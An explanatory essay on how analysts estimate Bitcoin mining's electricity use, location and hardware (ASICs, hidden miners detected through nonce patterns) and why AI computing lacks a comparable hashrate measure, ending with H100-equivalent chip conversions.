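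The same thing happened, with greater consequences, when profits soared in 2021. Between October 2020 and February 2021, the model's average rose from about 50 J/TH to almost 80, as if the world's mining machines had come to need 60% more electricity for the same work in four months. Later that year, China's ban left miners so short of space that some put new machines in storage, so they had little reason to fill their remaining racks with old ones.

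Neumueller checked the model against the sales of Canaan, one of the three largest manufacturers. Machines less than a year old made up 44.8% of the hashrate Canaan sold from 2017 to 2021, but only 12.1% of the network in the old model at the end of 2021. The revised model, which weights machines by age and allows two months for delivery, raised this to 20.9%. The share of machines less than three years old was about three quarters in both the revised model and Canaan's sales, compared with 59% in the old model.

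Canaan accounted for less than a fifth of the world's mining machine sales, and one of its 2020 machines sold unusually badly, so its customers may not be typical. Some machines sold in 2021 would also not have been running by the end of that year. Even so, the revised model may still include too many old machines. Neumueller acknowledges this and says Cambridge chose to be cautious because the data came from a single company.

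As another check, Neumueller used American import records for the weight of mining equipment that arrived between March 2022 and March 2023, and converted it to hashrate using the speed and weight of four Canaan models. This gave 55.8 EH/s. Scaling that up by the American share of mining gave 147 EH/s worldwide, compared with an actual increase of 131 EH/s. The import figure includes only new machines, while the increase in hashrate also reflects old ones switching off, so the two are not quite comparable. But they suggest that new machines could account for all of the growth.

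The revision reduced Cambridge's estimate for 2021 from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh, and for 2022 from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed, because machines were improving so fast that old ones soon became unprofitable and dropped out of the model anyway. The 15 TWh error for 2021 came almost entirely from a wrong guess about which machines were running, and is proportionally far larger than the likely error in that year's average hashrate.

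### Do the two methods agree?

In June 2023, two months before the revision, Coin Metrics estimated that Bitcoin was drawing 13.4 GW. CoinDesk reports that this was 13% below Cambridge's index, which implies about 15.4 GW for Cambridge. The revision lowered Cambridge's estimate for the year to date by 7%. Applying the same cut to Cambridge's June figure gives about 14.3 GW.

Cooling may account for most of the remaining gap. Coin Metrics multiplied average efficiency by hashrate, while Cambridge added 10% for overheads. Adding the same 10% to Coin Metrics' figure gives 14.7 GW, which is within about 3% of Cambridge's even though the two used very different methods to guess which machines were running.

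The agreement is weaker evidence that the rest of the calculation is right. Cambridge gets its hashrate from Coin Metrics, and both rely on manufacturers' efficiency ratings, though Cambridge adjusts them with help from experts. Those ratings may not match machines in real use, because miners can change a machine's settings to make it run faster or use less power. If the ratings are wrong, both estimates could be off in the same direction.

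Asking miners directly avoids some of this guesswork, because they know which machines they own and can read their electricity meters. The firms in Cambridge Judge Business School's 2025 survey had 48% of the world's hashrate, or about 1% each on average, so many of them must have been very large. Large firms may run more efficient machines than the rest of the network. Merritt and Waters put the network average at 32.2 J/TH in November 2023, while the listed mining companies Marathon, CleanSpark and Riot reported 24.4, 26.4 and 27.7. If the surveyed firms averaged 25 J/TH and the rest of the network 35, applying the survey's average to the whole network would underestimate its electricity use by 17%.

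A recent estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use also looks low. *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported in September that Bitcoin used about 138 TWh a year and that this had barely changed in years. At November's hashrate of 1,038 EH/s, that implies an average of 15.2 J/TH, or 13.8 J/TH after allowing 10% for overheads. According to Merritt and Waters, the most efficient machines in use in late 2023 needed 18 to 22 J/TH, so the average machine now would have to be clearly more efficient than the best machines then. Low profits have pushed out many older machines, but if the real average is 18 J/TH, Bitcoin uses about 164 TWh a year before overheads and 180 TWh with them.

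## Can analysts tell which countries the mining is in?

The blockchain does not record where miners' machines are, so mapping Bitcoin mining requires outside evidence, which is much easier to distort than blockchain data.

### Cambridge's mining map

Mining pools have the most useful records. Miners connect to a pool's servers, and their IP addresses usually indicate which country they are in. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked several pools to report only how much of their hashrate came from each country, so it never saw the addresses. It combined the pools' figures, assumed that the rest of the network had the same mix of countries, and published a map with monthly data starting in September 2019.

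Suppose the cooperating pools have 60 EH/s between them, half of it from Chinese addresses, and the blockchain gives a worldwide total of 180 EH/s. The map would then show China with half the total, or 90 EH/s, although the pools' records account for only 30 EH/s in China.

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of the hashrate fell from 75.5% when the data began to 46% in April 2021. The pools that supplied the data had about 35% of the network's hashrate that month, and never more than about 38%. China's true share in April 2021 could therefore have been anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 65% was in China, to 81%, if all of it was. Neither extreme is likely, but the pools' data alone cannot narrow the range.

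The sample may not have been typical. Pools that once had their headquarters in China dominated it, and Cambridge concedes that early versions of the map seemed too heavily weighted towards China, but notes that these pools had servers around the world and low fees that attracted many foreign members. The mix of pools also changed when Foundry, an American pool, joined the sample in February 2021. The American share on the map rose from 10.6% in January to 16.8% in April, and some of that rise may have come from adding Foundry rather than from new American mines.

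Still, the map showed at least one real migration. Miners had long described moving their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan in the rainy season for cheap hydropower. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining on the map rose from 14.9% at the start of the season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. The addresses were evidently good enough to track a large migration that miners had little reason to hide.

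Even then, some miners used virtual private networks (VPNs) or proxy servers, which make a connection seem to come from somewhere else. This visibly distorted one pool's figure for the province of Zhejiang, so Cambridge divided Zhejiang's hashrate among the pool's other Chinese provinces in proportion to their size.

### China's 2021 ban

In June 2021, the Chinese government cracked down on mining, and the world's hashrate fell by 38% that month. This gave analysts a rare chance to check the map against the blockchain. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) quotes Cambridge figures showing that China had 70.9 EH/s in May, or 44% of the total. If every Chinese miner had stopped and nobody else had changed, the total would have fallen by 44%.

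The June fall was a little smaller than that, but DSHR's Blog puts the drop from peak to trough at more than half. Comparing a peak with a trough exaggerates the change, because the highest and lowest estimates are usually partly due to luck. The lowest daily figure, 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, must be too. Any miners in China who kept operating would make the fall smaller than China's real share. The figures suggest that the map's estimate for China was roughly right or somewhat too low.

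The map then became much less reliable. China's share on the map was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. The table gives the map's figures in EH/s, rounded. The totals for August, September and January come from dividing a country's hashrate by its share, using figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

| Month | China's share | China | Rest of the world | Total |
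|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 44% | 71 | 90 | 161 |
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 | 121 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 22% | 30 | 106 | 137 |
| January 2022 | 21% | 40 | 148 | 188 |

Cambridge doubted that Chinese miners could have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines within a month. It thought many had never stopped mining. In its view, they had probably used foreign proxies to hide their location just after the ban, then grown more confident and switched to Chinese ones.

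The totals support this. Between August and September, China's hashrate rose by 30 EH/s on the map, but the world's rose by only about 16 EH/s. The rest of the world therefore lost about 15 EH/s on the map, at a time when mining outside China was booming. The simplest explanation is that at least 15 EH/s of the hashrate recorded elsewhere in August was actually in China, which would put China's share that month at 12% or more. A change in the sample could have contributed, but it would have to be large.

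Some of the hidden machines probably appeared under Ireland and Germany. Together, the two countries had about 11 EH/s on the map in August, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either. The timing also makes a sudden Chinese comeback unlikely. Chinese mining reappeared on the map in September, and *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), notes that Chinese regulators issued a blanket ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining on the 24th of that month.

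Hiding from a ban by connecting through a distant server appears to cost a miner little. If the detour delays news of each block by 0.2 seconds, the miner wastes 0.2 seconds out of every 600 on a block that is already out of date, which costs it about 0.03% of its income. This weakens Cambridge's argument that false locations normally matter only moderately because the detour slows the connection and costs the miner money.

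None of this affected the estimate of the total, because a hash counts the same whatever address it comes from. Blockchain data showed that the hashrate had recovered to 193.64 EH/s by 21 December 2021, nearly its level before the ban, but the map did not show clearly where the recovery was happening.

### Newer estimates

Cambridge's map data end in January 2022, and Komaromi and colleagues describe the project as discontinued. More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data site owned by Luxor, which runs a mining pool and sells firmware and hardware. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that the United States had 36.7% of the hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, Russia 17.2% and China 12.2%.

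China's hashrate is about 115 EH/s, around 60% more than the map showed just before the ban. Its share of the global total is much lower only because mining elsewhere has grown about ninefold.

Luxor gives no error ranges for these figures, and Chinese miners still have good reason to hide. Other evidence at least suggests that mining there is substantial. In a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025), miners described a quiet comeback that relied on cheap electricity in energy-rich provinces. Several sources in the mining-machine trade told TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) that Xinjiang was a recurring destination. The estimates also reflect reported events. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at about 145 EH/s for the fourth quarter of that year. ForkLog reports a later fall from 125 to 120 EH/s, which analysts linked to raids on miners in Xinjiang in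 December.

Cambridge Judge Business School's 2025 survey of mining firms found that 75.4% of their hashrate was in the United States. Cambridge warned that the survey over-represented American firms and under-represented Russian ones, so this is not an estimate for the whole world. But the surveyed firms had 48% of the world's hashrate, which implies that the United States had at least about 36%. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026) gives the United States 37.5% in January 2026, which would leave almost nothing for American miners outside the survey. The American share may have fallen between the survey and January 2026. Otherwise, either Hashrate Index's figure is too low or the survey overstated how much American mining it covered.

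Cambridge's second survey covers a little more than half of the hashrate. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) describes the preliminary results, including an estimate that Bitcoin was using electricity at an annual rate of about 190 TWh in December 2025. Hydropower has overtaken natural gas as the surveyed miners' largest energy source, but some of this apparent change is due to the new survey's better coverage of places such as Ethiopia.

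For most countries, the blockchain total doesn't help analysts check such estimates. Philpot reports that Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. Iran lost more than three quarters of its hashrate, but the drop was only about 0.7% of a 1,000 EH/s network, well within the 2.2% error of a two-week estimate. China's 2021 shutdown was obvious in the total because China had so much of the world's mining.

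### Following the machines

Miners can disguise an IP address in minutes, but hiding a container of mining machines from customs is harder. Komaromi and colleagues used trade records to estimate where the machines go, and analysts also use trade records for AI chips. All the major manufacturers of mining machines are in mainland China, so Chinese exports should include most of the machines that miners elsewhere buy new.

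The IMF researchers collected monthly data on Chinese exports from January 2018 to August 2023 under two customs codes that cover mining machines. About 32% of these exports went to Hong Kong, which hosts little mining but re-exports many Chinese goods. The researchers therefore excluded shipments from the mainland to Hong Kong and added Hong Kong's re-exports to other countries.

The main difficulty is that the same codes cover other computers. About a quarter of the exports went to the United States, and nearly all the top 20 destinations were rich or industrial economies that had other uses for such equipment. To separate mining from ordinary demand, the researchers looked for surges. They fitted a trend to each country's imports before a possible starting month, then measured how far later imports rose above it, relative to the usual variation around it. If a country's imports normally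 differed from the trend by about 20% and then rose to 44% above it, its score would be about 2, because the measure uses logarithms and 1.2 × 1.2 is 1.44. They chose the starting month that gave the highest average score.

Countries with a larger share of these imports also tended to have a larger share of mining on Cambridge's map, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of each economy. In Argentina, for example, annual imports during the 2021–22 boom were roughly 700% above their 2018–20 average, and Cambridge's estimates of Argentine mining rose around the same time. The agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. VPNs can distort Cambridge's map, but they don't affect customs records. However, a correlation across many countries can be strong even when the figures for individual countries are badly wrong, so the agreement does not show that either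 method can measure one country's share to within a few percentage points.

The researchers then used quarterly data for 45 countries to study what drives the surges. Surges were larger when bitcoin prices were higher and smaller when machines were more expensive. Between 2020 and 2021, the average bitcoin price rose from about $10,900 to $47,000, and the researchers' index of machine costs also roughly quadrupled. Their model implies that market changes should have raised the surge score by 0.75, and the median country's score rose by 0.76. The researchers fitted the model to data that included those two years, so the close match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

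Cool weather and cheap electricity help explain which countries had the largest surges. In the model, a country's score is 0.84 higher if its average temperature is 9.6°C rather than 26.6°C, and 0.40 higher if electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour rather than 21, though the evidence for electricity prices is weaker. The researchers also expected more mining in countries that restrict moving money abroad, since miners can turn local electricity into an asset they can sell anywhere. The estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. The model explains only about a quarter of the variation in the scores.

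Even perfect export records would not be enough to work out a country's hashrate. The records cover only departures from China or Hong Kong, so they miss later resales between other countries and do not show whether a machine is running. Some exports after the ban may also have been second-hand machines leaving China, which would add to another country's imports without adding to the world's stock.

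The records are least useful for China, because a machine that goes from a Chinese factory to a mine in Xinjiang never crosses a border and so does not appear in them.

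## How did specialised chips divide the mining market?

Customs officials can roughly count mining machines because miners buy a distinct product. In 2009, people mined bitcoin on home computers, but by 2013 mining had moved to chips that can do nothing else.

### From home computers to ASICs

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) traces how mining hardware became more specialised. Miners began with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. Software for mining on GPUs appeared in autumn 2010, and in June 2011 developers published designs for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure for a particular task. The first ASICs reached miners in January 2013.

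The table works out the energy per hash from each machine's speed and power draw, using Intel's 130-watt rating for the CPU.

| Hardware | First used for mining | Example | Hashes per second | Energy (J/TH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | Intel Core i7-990x | 33 million | 4,000,000 |
| GPU | 2010 | AMD 7970 | 675 million | 300,000 |
| FPGA | 2011 | Four-chip board | 860 million | 45,000 |
| First ASICs | 2013 | Avalon | 66 billion | 9,100 |
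| Later ASIC | 2016 | Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 98 |

The newest machine listed in MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, Bitmain's Antminer S23 XP Hyd, needs about 9 joules per terahash, a thousandth of what the first Avalon needed. Much of that gain came from smaller transistors. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that ASICs went from the 130-nanometre to the 3-nanometre generations of chip manufacturing by 2024.

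The Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik, the first person to receive an Avalon, earned about 15 bitcoins with it on the first day. Such returns couldn't last, because every new machine raised the difficulty for everyone. Taylor calculates that difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks since Bitcoin began. At that rate, a machine that earns one bitcoin in its first fortnight earns 0.88 in the second and 0.77 in the third. Over its lifetime it earns only a little over eight bitcoins, 57% of them in the first three months.

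GPUs used about 33 times as much electricity per hash as an Avalon, so their owners were soon paying more for power than they earned from mining. The same later happened to FPGA owners.

### Why hashrates don't add up

An ASIC is fast because one calculation is built into its circuits. SHA-256 puts data through 64 rounds of simple operations, and Bitcoin applies it twice, for a total of 128 rounds. Taylor describes early chips with a separate piece of circuitry for each round, arranged like an assembly line. At every tick of the chip's clock, each attempt moves one step along and a finished hash comes off the end. In a 2019 talk, *ASIC design for mining*, David Vorick, who ran a company that made mining ASICs, explains that a chip can usually detect a failed attempt after 121 rounds and skip the rest.

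A Bitcoin ASIC can compute only one hash function, SHA-256. It cannot mine Litecoin, an early rival to Bitcoin that uses scrypt, or Monero, a currency designed for privacy that uses RandomX. But it can mine Bitcoin Cash, which also uses SHA-256, so it makes sense to add the hashrates of Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash.

Monero's hashrate cannot be meaningfully added to Bitcoin's, because Monero uses a different algorithm, RandomX, and a RandomX hash takes far more work than one of Bitcoin's SHA-256 hashes. Pool figures from the mining calculator WhatToMine imply that in 2026 all of Monero's miners together computed about 5.8 billion hashes per second. One Antminer S9, an old Bitcoin-mining machine, computes over 2,000 times as many SHA-256 hashes per second while drawing 1.3 kilowatts. According to Bitmain, its Antminer X9, a machine for mining Monero, computes a million hashes per second on 2,472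 watts. Matching Monero's network would take about 5,800 X9s, drawing about 14 megawatts.

GPUs can run many hash functions, so analysts can use their speeds to convert one currency's hashrate into another's. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) did this for GPU-mined currencies in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*. They collected the speeds of 12 popular cards and found that a card computes between 1.72 and 2.45 Ergo hashes in the time it takes to compute one Ethereum hash, with a median of 1.94. Ergo's hashrate rose by 123 trillion hashes per second in September 2022, which is equivalent to about 64 trillion Ethereum hashes per second at the median ratio, or 50 trillion at the highest.

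That range is wide even for similar machines. An analyst could time Bitcoin's and Monero's hash functions on a CPU, but the resulting rate would not apply to the ASICs that do Bitcoin's hashing.

### Attempts to keep ASICs out

Some developers saw ASICs as a threat because only a few companies could make them. In *PoW change and key reuse* (February 2018), dEBRYUNE and dnaleor described the Monero project's fear that a government could force these companies to add a remote kill switch, or allow only licensed miners to buy the machines. They thought licensing general-purpose computers would probably be infeasible.

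One defence was to choose a hash function that needs a lot of memory. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used one called Ethash. *Blockchain Consensus Algorithms* (2020) describes how a miner hashes the block header and nonce, then repeatedly reads from pseudo-random places in a large dataset and mixes in the data it reads. The dataset is too big to keep on the processor, so the machine spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which faster arithmetic circuits don't speed up.

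Biryukov and Feher, in *Portrait of a Miner in a Landscape*, estimate that the first Ethash ASICs were only two to five times as efficient as GPUs. The advantage was 10 to 30 times for Equihash, a memory-heavy function used by Zcash, compared with about 3,000 times for the S9 in Bitcoin mining. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019) correctly calls the first decade of cryptocurrencies "a history of failed attempts" to prevent profitable ASICs, but memory-heavy functions did greatly reduce the advantage of ASICs over GPUs.

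Other currencies chained several hash functions together, such as X11, which uses 11, and manufacturers built ASICs for that too. *Prospective Hybrid Consensus for Project PAI* (2019) concludes that ASICs tend to appear for any function once there is enough money in it. One reason, according to Vorick, is that companies like Nvidia have to design a GPU for many uses and conditions, while an ASIC maker can cut everything that one task doesn't need.

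Monero's developers also tried changing the function, and planned a small change twice a year. Each change would make ASICs built for the old version useless, while CPU and GPU owners would only have to update their software. Vorick predicted in 2019 that this would work for two more years at most, because manufacturers were developing flexible mining chips that could be adapted to the changes.

Monero switched to RandomX later that year. The Monero Project wanted a function that could run well only on hardware with the main components of a CPU, so that a specialised chip would perform much like a CPU. This deterred manufacturers for nearly four years. Bitmain announced the Antminer X5 in September 2023, but the news site CriptoNoticias describes it as built from RISC-V chips, which are general-purpose processors. The X9 followed. According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, Monero's developers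 released a revised RandomX in March 2026 that should reduce the advantage of both machines without shutting them out.

### Monero's hidden miners

Monero's first change took effect on 6 April 2018. Bitmain had announced the Antminer X3, an ASIC for the old function, only three weeks earlier, according to crypto.news' *Monero’s Scheduled Upgrade to Soon Reveal the Extent of ‘Secretive’ ASIC Mining*. Yet CriptoNoticias reported that Monero's hashrate fell to about 20% of its previous level, so somebody had apparently been running many ASICs already.

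In 2019, Coin Metrics looked for traces of ASICs on Monero, using the same kind of nonce analysis as for Bitcoin. Monero had by then changed its function three times. Difficulty fell after every change, and two of the changes each ended an unusual pattern in the winning nonces. Difficulty had risen sharply when those patterns first appeared. Coin Metrics suggested that the first change stopped one generation of ASICs, and that a second generation arrived soon after the second change and lasted until the third. CryptoGlobe (2019) reported an 83% drop in hashrate after the third change, in March 2019.

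The nonces prove that a large group of miners chose nonces in the same odd way until the function changed, though this alone doesn't show that they had ASICs. The pattern could also have come from a quirk in a popular old program, which would have disappeared when every miner had to install new software. But replacing a program would not remove four fifths of the hashrate, so hidden ASICs are a much more likely explanation.

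The ASICs' exact share is harder to determine, because the fall in hashrate after the change of hash function can overstate or understate it. If ASICs had 70% of the hashrate and a third of the other miners forgot to update, the hashrate would still fall by 80%. Lower difficulty also attracts new GPU miners, who replace some of the lost hashrate and make the ASICs' share look smaller. Hashes under the old and new functions are also different units, although dEBRYUNE and dnaleor expected the changes to have little effect on the speed of ordinary hardware.

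Vorick, an industry insider, wrote in a post quoted in DSHR's Blog's *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (2018) that secret ASICs had mined Monero since early 2017 and made up more than half of its hashrate for almost a year before anyone noticed. Vorick's sources are anonymous, but the estimate fits the size of the fall in hashrate.

Biryukov and Feher tested whether hidden ASICs were mining Zcash by estimating how much of the hashrate came from the most popular GPU mining programs. These programs took a fee of about 2% by mining for their developers for 72 seconds in every hour. The researchers identified the developers' addresses, estimated the hashrate behind them, and multiplied by 50 to get the programs' total hashrate. Before Zcash ASICs went on sale, the programs accounted for 60% to 80% of the network's hashrate. The rest could have come from GPU miners who used free software or had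 disabled the fee, and the programs' share did not decline steadily, as it would have if hidden ASICs were taking over. The share collapsed once manufacturers began shipping ASICs in June 2018. The number of miners recorded in the pools each day fell from about 60,000 in April to 13,000 by the end of November.

However, the researchers admit that the owner of secret ASICs could evade the test by sending some of the chips' output to the developers' addresses, which would cost only about 2% of income.

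### Bit 41 of Ethereum's nonce

The evidence for hidden ASICs in Ethereum is more ambiguous. An Ethereum nonce has 64 bits, and if miners chose nonces at random, each bit would average 0.5 over many blocks. Coin Metrics found that bit 41 did so until mid-March 2018, when it started to be 0 increasingly often. Bitmain announced its first Ethereum ASIC, the Antminer E3, in April and promised first deliveries for 16 July.

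The shift is too large to be chance. If machines with a share *s* of the hashrate always set the bit to 0 and all others choose at random, the average is (1 − *s*)/2, so a 10% share lowers it to 0.45. Ethereum had roughly 6,000 blocks a day, enough to measure the average to within about 0.0065 and reveal even a 5% share.

A new way of choosing nonces certainly spread among Ethereum miners from March. This looks more like many people installing an updated GPU mining program than one company testing machines in secret, because the change appeared in all five of the largest pools, and at the same rate in Ethereum Classic, a separate currency that split from Ethereum in 2016. The timing, however, suggests that Bitmain, or someone with early access to its machines, was mining with them four months before the first deliveries.

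The July evidence for the E3 is stronger. On the date of the first promised deliveries, the average dropped again, this time only in Ethereum and only in two of the five pools, Sparkpool and F2Pool, both run from China. Machines arriving in batches at a few large Chinese mines would produce that pattern. But Coin Metrics knew only the announced delivery date, not who received the machines or which pools they joined.

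Unlike Monero, Ethereum did not change its function in response. Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, wrote at the time that the E3 was not much more efficient than graphics cards, and that Ethereum planned to give up proof of work anyway. Because no rule change disabled the ASICs, there was no sudden fall in hashrate from which to estimate how many were in use.

### Where Ethereum's GPUs went

Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, an event known as the Merge. In proof of stake, people who deposit some of the currency take turns adding blocks. A week before the switch, Ethereum's miners were computing about 874 trillion hashes per second, mostly on GPUs, and the Merge immediately made that hashing useless to the network.

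Kiffer and colleagues tracked Ethereum's hashrate as it moved to other currencies, using their exchange rates between hash functions. At the peak, on the day of the Merge, at least 41% of it had moved. Most went to Ethereum Classic, whose hashrate rose from 50 to 308 trillion hashes per second. Bitcoin, the largest proof-of-work currency, had no noticeable increase, and neither did Litecoin or Dogecoin, because their miners use ASICs, which GPUs cannot compete with.

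The other currencies that GPUs could mine paid little. Mark D'Aria, who ran a company that sold used GPUs, told The Block that Ethereum provided 95% of GPU miners' income. If all of them had switched to other currencies, they would have had to share the remaining 5%. On the day of the Merge, Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor estimated in a BNN Bloomberg (2022) report that even the best Ethereum Classic miners were losing money, with gross margins of minus 30% to minus 40%. Vera estimated that only 25% of the hashrate was moving to other currencies, based on mining pools' own reports. Kiffer and colleagues used blockchain data instead and measured a brief spike.

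Five months later, income per hash was about 88% lower than it had been on Ethereum, and only about 12% of Ethereum's old hashrate was still mining other currencies. Some of those miners were betting on higher prices, and some heated their homes with the GPUs. The GPUs behind the rest of the old hashrate still existed but no longer left any trace on a blockchain. Owners could sell them, store them or rent them out. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved theirs to AI and other high-performance computing, where there is no public count of the work done.

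An ASIC owner would have had fewer choices. Ethereum ASICs could still mine Ethereum Classic and the small currencies that copied Ethereum's old rules. If Bitcoin abandoned proof of work, most of its machines would be scrap, because they could move only to other SHA-256 currencies, which are tiny by comparison.

### A handful of manufacturers

More than 37 groups had tried to build Bitcoin ASICs by 2017, according to Taylor, but the only leading makers publicly known were Bitmain and BitFury. That year, Vorick estimated that one company, clearly Bitmain, made about 80% of all Bitcoin mining chips. In Cambridge Judge Business School's 2024 survey, Bitmain's machines accounted for 82% of the hashrate, MicroBT's for 15% and Canaan's for 2.1%. The survey covered mostly American mining, and Coin Metrics' nonce-based estimates of Bitmain's share are lower, but all exceed half of the network.

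New makers face high costs before they sell anything. Vorick put the price of the masks, the patterned glass plates that a factory needs to print a modern chip, at $3 million to $5 million in 2019. Taylor puts it at about $500,000 for an older generation of chips in 2012. Being late is expensive too, since more than half of a machine's income could come in its first three months. According to Vorick, only two chip factories, TSMC and Samsung, mattered for mining. Cambridge Judge Business School names Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto as newcomers with notable orders, though their machines barely appeared in the survey.

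Specialisation makes a worldwide total hashrate meaningless, because each hash function needs its own unit of measurement, but it makes the machines for each function easier to count. A Bitcoin ASIC can only be for mining, whereas a GPU might be for games, films or AI, and the pattern of nonces can sometimes show that a particular ASIC model is running. An inspector would also have only a few manufacturers to visit. Monero's developers feared this concentration, but it would make a licensing scheme or a kill switch practical.

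Sales records would still miss the machines that manufacturers keep for themselves. ASICMiner, one of the first companies to build Bitcoin ASICs, originally planned to sell none and ran them in its own data centre. If Vorick is right about Monero, the owners of secret Monero ASICs also kept them for their own mining for most of a year. In both cases, the factory that made the chips would have had a record of the order.

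## Why does AI have no hashrate, and what unit can replace it?

Even miners who hid their ASICs left traces, because they could earn money only by publishing hashes, whereas AI companies earn money from work they never publish.

### What mining has and AI lacks

Five features of mining make hashrate measurable. All of a currency's miners do the same task. They publish their results, and each result takes a known number of attempts on average. Anyone can check a result with a single hash. And a miner who keeps a valid block secret earns nothing from it.

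Training has none of these features. Companies train models of different sizes, on different data and in different number formats. A training run produces a file of parameters, which many companies keep secret while they sell access to the model. Even a published file doesn't show how much computation went into it, because a good model could come from a large run or from a smaller one with better methods. Checking a company's claim about computation directly would mean repeating the run, which few organisations could afford.

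Inference looks more promising, because language models read and write text in standard pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies often charge by the token, but the cost of a token isn't fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The answers also go privately to the customers who paid for them. To check that a particular model wrote an answer, an outsider would need the model's parameters and would have to run it again.

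AI companies can also waste work, or avoid it by storing earlier results. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight Nvidia B300 chips served hundreds of coding sessions at once. When the chips had only their own memory, 60% of their work on input was on text they had already processed. With shared storage attached, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour. WEKA sells such storage and had an interest in the result, but the test shows why even a perfect count of operations would be a poor measure of useful work.

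### Token counts

Some companies report how many tokens they process. Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures have been growing roughly tenfold a year.

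Converting tokens into operations requires knowing the model's size. Each parameter a model uses takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses 30 billion parameters needs at least 60 billion operations per token. Processing all of Google's tokens with such a model would take 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 36,000 H100s running at full rated speed. With a model a tenth of the size, 3,600 H100s would be enough. Outsiders don't know which models process the tokens, so they can't tell how much of the growth in tokens comes from small models.

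Token totals also usually combine input and output. If Google's models process eight input tokens for every output token, the 1.2 billion include about 133 million output tokens. If the ratio is 128 to one, they include only about 9 million. The distinction matters because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one after another.

The number of tokens that the same chips can produce with the same model depends heavily on the length of the input. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips (about 3.4 million at the end of 2025) could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. The result ranged from 500 million to 20 billion per second, depending on how much text the model had to read for each request. An estimate of computing based on a token count could therefore be off by a factor of 40,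 even if the model were known.

### Training compute of released models

The other public trace is the models themselves. When a company discloses a model's size and the amount of training data, analysts usually assume six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, to train.

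Many leading companies disclose neither number. Analysts then often multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, so the estimate can't be used to check those hardware figures. Such estimates are still good enough to show a trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

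But even perfect estimates for every released model would cover little of the world's AI computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading designers' chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed for a year, those chips would do 5 × 10²⁹ operations, enough to train Grok 4 a thousand times. Most of the world's AI computing must therefore go to other uses, such as inference, experiments, failed runs and models that companies never release.

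### The H100-equivalent

Installed capacity is easier to count than work, and the usual unit for it is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI defines it by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

H100e per chip = peak dense 8-bit operations per second / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"Dense" means that the chip does every calculation. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives a speed twice as high, 3.958 × 10¹⁵. That figure assumes that half of the model's parameters are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. As far as Epoch AI knows, the largest training runs don't use this shortcut. An analyst who doesn't halve the advertised speed will therefore overestimate each chip's dense speed by a factor of two.

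Product names can cause the same error. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. When people in the industry talk about 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

The A100, the chip OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, does about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many, 6.24 × 10¹⁴, with 8-bit numbers. Dividing the 8-bit figure by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives 0.315 H100e, so GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were equivalent to about 7,900 H100s.

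Huawei's Ascend 910B is harder to convert because its published specifications differ. You et al. found 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for different versions. Doubling these speeds for 8-bit arithmetic gives 0.28 to 0.40 H100e per chip. Even if a data centre were known to hold exactly 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, its compute could be anywhere from 28,000 to 40,000 H100e.

Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed favours some over others. It suits training, but inference often uses 4-bit numbers, which newer chips process faster than 8-bit ones and the H100 does not. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e at 8-bit, but it can do 9 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That is 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed.

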